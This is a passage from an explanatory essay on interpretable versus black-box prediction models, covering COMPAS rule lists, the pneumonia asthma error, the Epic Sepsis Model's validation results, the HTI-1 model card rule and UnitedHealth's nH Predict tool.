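The man in this example could also tell which mistakes are not worth contesting. If a clerk records nine priors instead of six, the third rule applies either way. Readability helps less with errors in a person's favour, because someone whose record leaves out three offences has no reason to complain.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records into ten parts, built a list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. On average, the lists were right about 66.5% of people and COMPAS about 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. Eight other methods, including some that combine hundreds of decision trees, were about as accurate, and so was an even shorter list that leaves out sex.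 That list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

This is good evidence that COMPAS offered no extra accuracy in Broward County, at least when its ten-point scale is reduced to a yes or no. But all of these models were wrong for about a third of the people. In ProPublica's data, before Barenstein's correction, about 45% of defendants were rearrested, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. The records may contain little useful information beyond age and past offences. If so, extra complexity could not have helped, and the tie doesn't show how simple and complex models would compare on richer data.

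The rule lists don't settle the argument about race either. In one run, the program could use race as a condition, but none of the best lists included it. The lists still had a higher false alarm rate for Black defendants, as COMPAS did. The third rule, which is based on past crimes, helps explain this, because Angelino and colleagues found that Black defendants in the data had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

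### Scores that people can add up by hand

Some interpretable models use points instead of rules, as the imaginary bank does in the refused loan example. Officials and doctors have long designed such scoring systems by hand. A 1928 system for predicting parole violations gave prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Rudin, derives the points from data. Each factor gets a whole number between −10 and 10, and a factor with 0 points drops out. The method chooses the points that minimise a measure of how badly the resulting probabilities fit past cases, plus a penalty of λ for each factor that remains. One of its scores uses five factors, each worth 1 or −1 point, to predict whether somebody will be arrested within three years of release.

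Whole numbers make the score easy to calculate but the best score much harder to find. A developer could run an ordinary logistic regression and round the results, but Rudin says this tends to produce inaccurate models. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by adding, removing and rounding factors himself, and RiskSLIM helped him with the task.

### The asthma error in a pneumonia model

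The best-known example of a readable model exposing a mistake comes from medicine. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Their worry came from another program in the same project, which derived readable rules from the patient records. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients, whereas doctors believe their risk is higher.

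The rule was correct about the data. Caruana (2017) explains in slides that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. This care was so effective that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* warns against using such a model to decide who gets the care. If a hospital sends asthmatics home because the model rates them "low risk", they lose the treatment that lowered their risk.

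Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Those asthmatics would have received the same intensive treatment and survived at the same high rate, so the rule would have passed the test. People had to read the rule and know something about medicine to see what was wrong with it. Caruana thinks the neural network probably contained the same pattern, since it was trained on the same data. Even if the researchers had removed the asthma pattern from the network, they would not have known what other bad patterns it contained.

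Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, came back to the problem with a more accurate kind of readable model. It is an additive model, which means that each factor makes its own contribution to the risk and the computer adds the contributions up:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Doctors can plot each factor's contribution as a separate graph. They can also plot the terms the model includes for some pairs of factors. If the graph for asthma slopes the wrong way, they can remove or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

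Caruana (2022) lists other patterns found this way. A history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, presumably for the same reason as asthma. There were also sudden jumps at round-numbered ages, which he says are almost always caused by human behaviour or policy. He also shows a repair to the age graph for ages above 100.

Removing the asthma term doesn't give doctors the right number to replace it. Measuring the risk to untreated asthmatics would require withholding treatment, which would be unethical, so doctors have to rely on their own judgement for that part of the model. Caruana points out that whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, and the original model predicts this correctly.

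### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Supporters of readable models disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy. According to the abstract of the pneumonia paper, readable methods such as logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than neural networks and large collections of trees. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off. She criticises a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and did not come from any data.

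The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Caruana and colleagues compared black boxes with older readable methods, and they report that their additive models reached state-of-the-art accuracy. Rudin similarly objects to judging readable models by a decision tree method from 1984. She also limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and number of late payments, and accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images.

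Rudin's best example of readability improving accuracy is her work on New York City's electrical grid. Her team tried to predict failures from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the methods they tried differed by at most 1%. They gained far more by reading a model's results, noticing errors or false assumptions in the data, correcting them and starting again. A developer who can't read the model misses such problems, which would make black boxes slower to improve.

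In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the black boxes in the competition were no more accurate.

Much of this evidence comes from projects that Rudin worked on, so she has an interest in the result. But she also gives a reason to distrust the evidence on the other side. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have an incentive to tune their new method carefully and the old ones carelessly. The comparisons in her article and in the CORELS paper are from 2019 or earlier, so they don't test readable models against newer methods for tabular data.

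Rudin's theoretical argument doesn't depend on particular methods. It concerns the Rashomon set, her term for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. For example, if the best model is right 80% of the time, the set might include every model that is right at least 79% of the time. When the data are limited and noisy, many quite different models fit them about equally well, so the set is large and varied and probably contains some simple models. When several unrelated methods reach about the same accuracy, as they did in Broward County, Rudin takes it as a sign that the set is large.

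Under this argument, simple models are likely but not guaranteed, and she presents it as a theory that may or may not hold. It also implies that simple models should be harder to find when there is a lot of data and the answer is clear from the input. For instance, a person can name the animal in a photograph almost without error, but no short list of rules about pixels comes close to that accuracy.

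A large Rashomon set is also awkward for the people a model judges. Two models that are each wrong about a third of people could in principle disagree about two thirds of them. A defendant could be high-risk under one model and low-risk under another that is just as accurate. Rudin considers this choice of models an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. But the defendant could reasonably ask why they picked the one that rates him high-risk, and they could not justify their choice by saying it was the most accurate.

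### Two proposals for regulation

Rudin doesn't expect companies to switch to readable models voluntarily. They can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but nobody would pay to license three short rules. A very simple secret formula is also easy to reverse-engineer, which gives a company a reason to protect its formula by making it more complicated. Companies also usually don't suffer the consequences when a model's mistake harms a prisoner or patient.

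Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. A government could keep developers interested by paying a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. Rudin admits that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from useful work.

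Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A hospital could then decide whether an extra percentage point of accuracy was worth using a model its doctors can't check.

Both proposals depend on how hard somebody looks for a readable alternative. A company could try one crude decision tree, report that it did badly and keep using its black box. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to prevent this, but critics can only show that a better readable model exists if they have the data. They had it in Broward County because of Florida's open-records laws, but they usually won't have it for a private insurer or hospital. A certificate like the one from CORELS would help, since it proves that no better rule list of a given kind exists, though a regulator would still have to check which conditions the company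 had allowed in the rules.

The ban also needs a definition of equal performance. In Broward County, the difference between COMPAS and the rule list was smaller than the variation between test samples, so the decision would be easy. If a black box detects two more cancers in every thousand scans, someone has to decide whether being able to read the model is worth missing those two cancers. Rudin writes that she has not yet come across a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box. Her work has mostly been in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data fits in tables.

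### Images and text

An image model that used only five pixels would make no sense, so Rudin suggests a different kind of readability for pictures, based on how a birdwatcher explains an identification by pointing to the head or throat and comparing it with a typical example. Her colleagues built a neural network with an extra layer that makes similar comparisons. During training, the layer selects parts of pictures as prototypes for each species. To classify a new picture, the network measures how similar the picture's parts are to the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. For a clay-coloured sparrow, the user sees the parts of the bird that matched next to the prototypes for the head, throat and feathers.

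These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. They use the comparison with the prototypes to make their predictions, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. But only the last step is readable. An ordinary deep network still calculates how similar two heads are, and the user can't see whether it compared their shape, their colour or the blur in the background. Rudin's complaint that saliency maps show where the relevant part of the picture is, but not what the network does with it, also applies here to some extent.

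Black boxes that handle text are harder still to replace. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but argues that Rudin's remedy comes from a time when developers could still choose between a black box and a readable model. Developers in many fields no longer have that choice, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

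Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but not using it to make the decision. In a benefits office, the language model would read an applicant's letters and fill in facts such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of facts connected by explicit probabilities, would then calculate whether the person qualifies. Experts would design the diagram in advance, and an applicant could challenge any part of it.

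This design has not been tested, and Leonelli describes the translation from language into the network's categories as unsolved. If the language model misreads a letter and records that an unemployed woman has a job, the network will reason correctly from false information. She could at least see the error in the record and point it out, which she couldn't do if the language model had only written "not eligible".

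Leonelli's claim that the choice no longer exists is also too broad. A language model may be the only practical way to summarise a thousand letters, but a court that already has a defendant's age and criminal record in a table can still use three rules.

### Trusting a model without reading it

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, question whether people need to understand a model to rely on it. Astronomers combine signals from radio telescopes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Very different pictures can fit the data, which have large gaps. Machine learning could speed up the work, which has fallen years behind the observations. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method for this purpose, and have little need for an interpretable one, if other methods independently check its results. People trusted microscopes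 in much the same way before they understood how the instruments worked.

In the pneumonia case, more records from the same hospitals would not have counted as an independent check. Checking is even harder in court, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail over a high score, nobody can find out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Without an independent check, reading the model may be the only way to find this kind of mistake.

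### Whether people notice the mistakes of a model they can read

All of this assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and did not get the results they expected.

The participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. The simpler version was:

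price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For each apartment, everybody saw the same facts and the same prediction, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

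The last apartment tested whether participants would catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even if nobody would want that many. Participants who could see the formula corrected its prediction less than those with a black box did, even though they had all the information they needed to spot the mistake.

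| Experiment | What was different | Correction of the model's error on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | New York prices | Smaller with a visible model (p = 0.003) |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices divided by ten | Smaller with a visible model (p < 0.001) |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4 (800 people), no warning | No guessing of the model's prediction | Smaller with a visible model (p < 0.001) |
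| 4, with warning | Message about the unusual number of rooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the model had no effect. The effect in the first experiment was real but small. The sums of squares that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report imply a gap of roughly $37,000 between the two groups, on a prediction of $1.5 million.

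The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The last two experiments fit this explanation. When participants had already thought about the apartment themselves, or when they saw a red warning that it was unusual, a visible model no longer made them worse at correcting the error, though it didn't make them significantly better either.

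The participants were members of the public doing a small online task for a flat fee of $2.50 or less, with one kind of model. A doctor might notice that a patient is unusual without a red message, and a prisoner has a strong motive to study the rule that keeps him in prison. Still, the results cast serious doubt on the expectation that a busy judge or loan officer will catch errors just because the formula is on the screen.

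They are less of a problem for the kind of checking Rudin has in mind, in which somebody examines a model for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed the trap. They could see from the formula that it greatly overvalued extra bathrooms, and they say such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in the same way, before any doctor used the model on a patient.

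For everyday use, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. Some readable models make it easy to show less. Rudin describes a lender whose model is a list of grounds for refusal, one of which is a recent missed payment combined with a high share of past late payments. The list could run to several pages, but a refused applicant only needs to see the ground that applied to her, which is the actual reason for the decision.

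## The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm

The pneumonia researchers kept their neural network away from patients because they could not check what it had learned. Hospitals now use many prediction models on patients, including a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Hundreds of hospitals had it before independent researchers published a proper test.

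### What the alarm was meant to catch

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which the patient's organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, and Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in patients who don't have sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the alarm, said doctors often can't be certain that a patient has sepsis until afterwards.

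Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes or so, the software uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when the patient's score reaches it.

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It used penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one reportedly inside COMPAS, with a penalty on large weights. As with COMPAS, the public couldn't follow the model because the company didn't publish it, not because it was too complicated.

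The Epic Sepsis Model reached hospitals as a feature of software they already used. About 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, and by 2021 the sepsis model had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

These customers depended largely on Epic's own documents for evidence that the model worked. In a 2019 article by Aquino in the magazine CAP Today, a hospital user quoted figures from one of them. At a threshold of 4%, 16% of alerts were correct, and at 40%, half were. He also said that 93% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis at the lower threshold, and 97% at the higher one. Those last two figures are probably reversed, since a lower threshold flags more of the patients with sepsis and should leave fewer of them without an alert. Readers had no public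 report to check the figures against.

### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores for 27,697 adults with what happened to those patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

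They counted a patient as septic if the patient met the criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track sepsis nationally, or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it ranked a septic patient above one without sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Epic's documents and earlier reports had put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83.

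The AUC doesn't show how many alerts staff would get, because that depends on the threshold. Michigan's was 6. The published totals give these results:

| | Hospital stays | Per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, and the score reached 6 | 843 | 22 |
| Sepsis, but the score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 44 |
| No sepsis, but the score reached 6 | 6,128 | 159 |
| No sepsis, and the score stayed below 6 | 29,775 | 774 |

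The model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged, was 33% (22 of 66). Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turned out to have sepsis, was 12% (22 of 181), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Since 18% of all stays would have produced an alert, the researchers worried that doctors and nurses would tire of the alerts and start ignoring them.

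Some news coverage confused these measures. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identifies people at risk of sepsis 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the AUC, and at Michigan's threshold the model identified only 33% of them.

An alert is most useful when doctors haven't yet noticed the problem. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics anyway, either before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 did not get them that soon, so an alert might have helped them. That is about 5 patients per 1,000 hospital stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

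Wong and colleagues correctly describe those 183 as 7% of septic patients, but that group includes patients whom doctors treated promptly. The model must have found a larger share of those treated late.

### Epic's reply

Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified these patients, who might otherwise have been missed, and that it had been shown to spot sepsis up to four hours before clinicians. The company also objected to the threshold, saying it was low and suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

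According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Michigan had chosen a threshold within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing two thirds of septic patients and would have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

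Epic also complained that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and this complaint has more merit. Later results suggest that fitting a sepsis model to local patients helps. But if a model needs local tuning, Michigan couldn't tell from Epic's figures from other hospitals how well it would work at Michigan.

The company also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and customers could find accuracy figures on Epic's customer website. Defendants get to see far less of COMPAS. But patients had no access, and neither did researchers at hospitals without Epic's software. ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* reported Singh's view that it is hard to know how far to trust a confidential information sheet without an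 independent evaluation.

If Epic's account is right, its customers had the formula for up to three years before what the Michigan team called the first independent validation. They could not determine from the formula alone how often the model was wrong.

### When sepsis starts

Singh said the two sides defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. He said Epic had built a model of sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians."

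Timing matters so much because the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The model appears to have predicted sepsis 45 minutes early, but the doctor already suspected it before the score rose.

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They found that when septic patients got antibiotics, the typical order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. They then measured the model's performance on 77,582 stays three times, each time ignoring more of the later scores:

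| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors were taken to suspect sepsis once they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Before doctors placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model did not help to identify sepsis before doctors recognised it.

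Part of this drop may come from how the researchers measured it. They gave each patient the highest score reached in the time counted. A septic patient might have only a few hours before the first order, while a patient who never needed such an order could have several days in which to reach a high score. The researchers also built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only information such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is the better evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions.

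### Results at other hospitals

External validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Kamran and colleagues found the lowest value at Michigan. The highest came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, which was closer to Epic's own approach. The model did badly again in two county emergency departments in Texas, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). It caught 14.7% of septic patients, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

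The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers from three universities found the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good alarm would be especially valuable in these hospitals.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before. Hospitals train the new version on their own past patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs.

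In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The first version was still running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and this time independent researchers got similar results.

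The model still gives many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, which had the lowest figure, that is about 188 flagged patients per 1,000 visits, of whom 25 had sepsis.

Even the 60% figure is somewhat favourable to the alarm. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of them on arrival, but the alarm had no reliable score for them.

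Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing the scores to staff. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition the government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, and 0.85 under the CDC's. The model and the patients were the same each time, so a vendor free to choose the definition could pick the one that gave the AUC it wanted to advertise.

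The new version also does better on the test the old one failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant decline in performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, although the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell to 0.75 in one of their checks, which stopped at the first lactate order.

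Epic changed the method, the definition of sepsis and the source of the training data at the same time, and neither team trained a readable model on the same local records. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the trees, so the result may not count against Rudin's argument, even though the model that is harder to read works better.

Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one. Outside evaluation had exposed the problem and Epic had produced a better model, but no hospital was obliged to install it.

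### Relying on a model without understanding it

A doctor can't follow hundreds of decision trees, so the new version is opaque by complexity even to hospitals that have every detail of it. The strongest argument for using such a model is that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. They rely on evidence that these drugs work. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can likewise use an AI model of proven reliability without understanding it. A convincing explanation also doesn't make a treatment safe, since doctors had one for bloodletting, which they practiced for centuries.

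The sepsis research partly supports this view. The model's first version was a fairly simple formula that administrators could apparently look up, and it performed badly for years. Kamran and colleagues exposed its main weakness using only the scores and the times of doctors' orders. Knowing that antibiotics were an input helped them explain the result, but they didn't need to know this to measure it.

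London's argument only works for a model that somebody has independently tested. A drug company can't get a new drug approved by telling regulators that it has seen good results and keeps them in a document for customers. Before 2021, Epic's model was in roughly that position. The argument is a good answer to the objection that a model is too complicated to understand, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates, because without them nobody can know whether the model is reliable.

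Proving reliability is also harder for the new sepsis model than for a drug, because the model is trained separately at each hospital, while a pill has the same ingredients everywhere. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold because the model had done well there could miss many septic patients.

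In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to employ data scientists who can do such local tests. They feared that more complex models might make local testing impossible, in which case developers would have to publish more or share code and data on request. They were too pessimistic about the second version, which five health systems have managed to test. But those were large organisations with research staff, and a small rural hospital may have nobody to run the tests.

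Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, and by that standard the sepsis alarm's benefit is still unproven. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have passed a test of its predictions but could still have killed people. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the sepsis alarm saved lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. They consider that study open to serious bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who are looking out for sepsis may record more mild cases. This would lower the death rate even if nobody's treatment improved.

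### The federal rule on predictive tools

The US government tried to get some of the missing information to hospitals through a rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, so ONC's conditions for certification affect almost all of them.

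HTI-1 covers any tool that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in support of a decision. This definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is broad enough to include both versions of the sepsis model. Companies don't have to offer such tools, but if they supply one as part of certified software, they must tell users about it.

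HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what companies must disclose. The list includes who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, what data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether it uses certain demographic or social information about patients. The agency calls this information a "model card". Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

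With a good card, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert could find out which patients the developer trained the model on without asking an administrator. The rule leaves users to decide whether a tool is valid and safe, so it would not have stopped Epic from supplying a model with an AUC of 0.63. It also requires disclosure only to users of the software, so a patient or an outside researcher may still see nothing.

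The agency has since proposed to delete the model card requirement. This is one of seven revisions to certification criteria in its HTI-5 proposal, which would also remove 34 of the 60 criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes. The agency wants to reduce costs for developers and hospitals. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The cards had been compulsory for only about a year, which left little time to demonstrate any benefit. In a letter about the proposal on 27 February 2026, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

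The proposal had apparently not been adopted by late August 2026, when ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still said the agency "proposes" the removal. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* says the change would take effect as soon as a final rule does. Until then, companies have to provide the cards, but only for tools they supply as part of certified health records. The requirement doesn't cover a prediction tool that an insurer runs on its own systems to decide how much of a patient's care to pay for.

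## nH Predict and health insurance denials

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital, including how many days they will spend in a nursing facility. Its owner, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group and uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to stop paying for care. The company denies this.

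The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it doesn't cover. But it has to cover whatever traditional Medicare would, including a nursing facility stay for someone who needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it elsewhere.

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 and living in Wisconsin when he broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurer in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

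### How a prediction can lead to a denial

UnitedHealth Group's fullest public account of nH Predict is its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For each patient, nH Predict estimates the length of stay, the amount of therapy, the likely improvement, the help needed at home and the risk of returning to hospital. It bases these estimates on a database of about six million past patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

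A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimates to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the dates for checking whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. On each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. Only a physician can deny coverage. The company states that its physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

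Even if all of this is true, a prediction can affect who gets a denial. Suppose two patients both need 25 days of care, but the tool predicts 17 days for one and 25 for the other. If the coordinator schedules their reviews for those days, the first patient could lose coverage on day 17, while nobody considers stopping the second patient's coverage until day 25. A physician makes both decisions, but the timing comes from the prediction. The company says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment, so how often this happens depends on how freely they depart from the prediction.

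The news outlet STAT reported that clinical staff had little freedom to depart from the prediction. Cofone cites its finding that managers told them to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that this was a target for 2023, that it appeared in internal documents, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target probably applied to an average over many patients. If so, a coordinator could let one patient stay ten extra days only if others left earlier than predicted.

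This is good evidence that the company pressured staff to follow the tool, but it doesn't show that a physician ignored Medicare's criteria in Lokken's case or any other.

### A denial rate that more than doubled

In October 2024, the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, which contains prior authorization figures that insurers had not previously disclosed. Prior authorization requires a patient to get the insurer's approval before receiving care. The report draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

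The overall denial rate for 2019 was 8.7%, according to an article about the Senate report in testimony published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so that figure includes six months with nH Predict. Testing critics' frequent claim that the rate more than doubled after the insurer started using the tool would require figures from 2018 or earlier.

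UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other kinds of automation, and in early 2021 it tested a separate model for authorizing care. The minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more denials, and attributed the extra denials to evidence against the requested care that the original reviewers had missed. If that was right, some of the extra denials were of requests that didn't meet the criteria.

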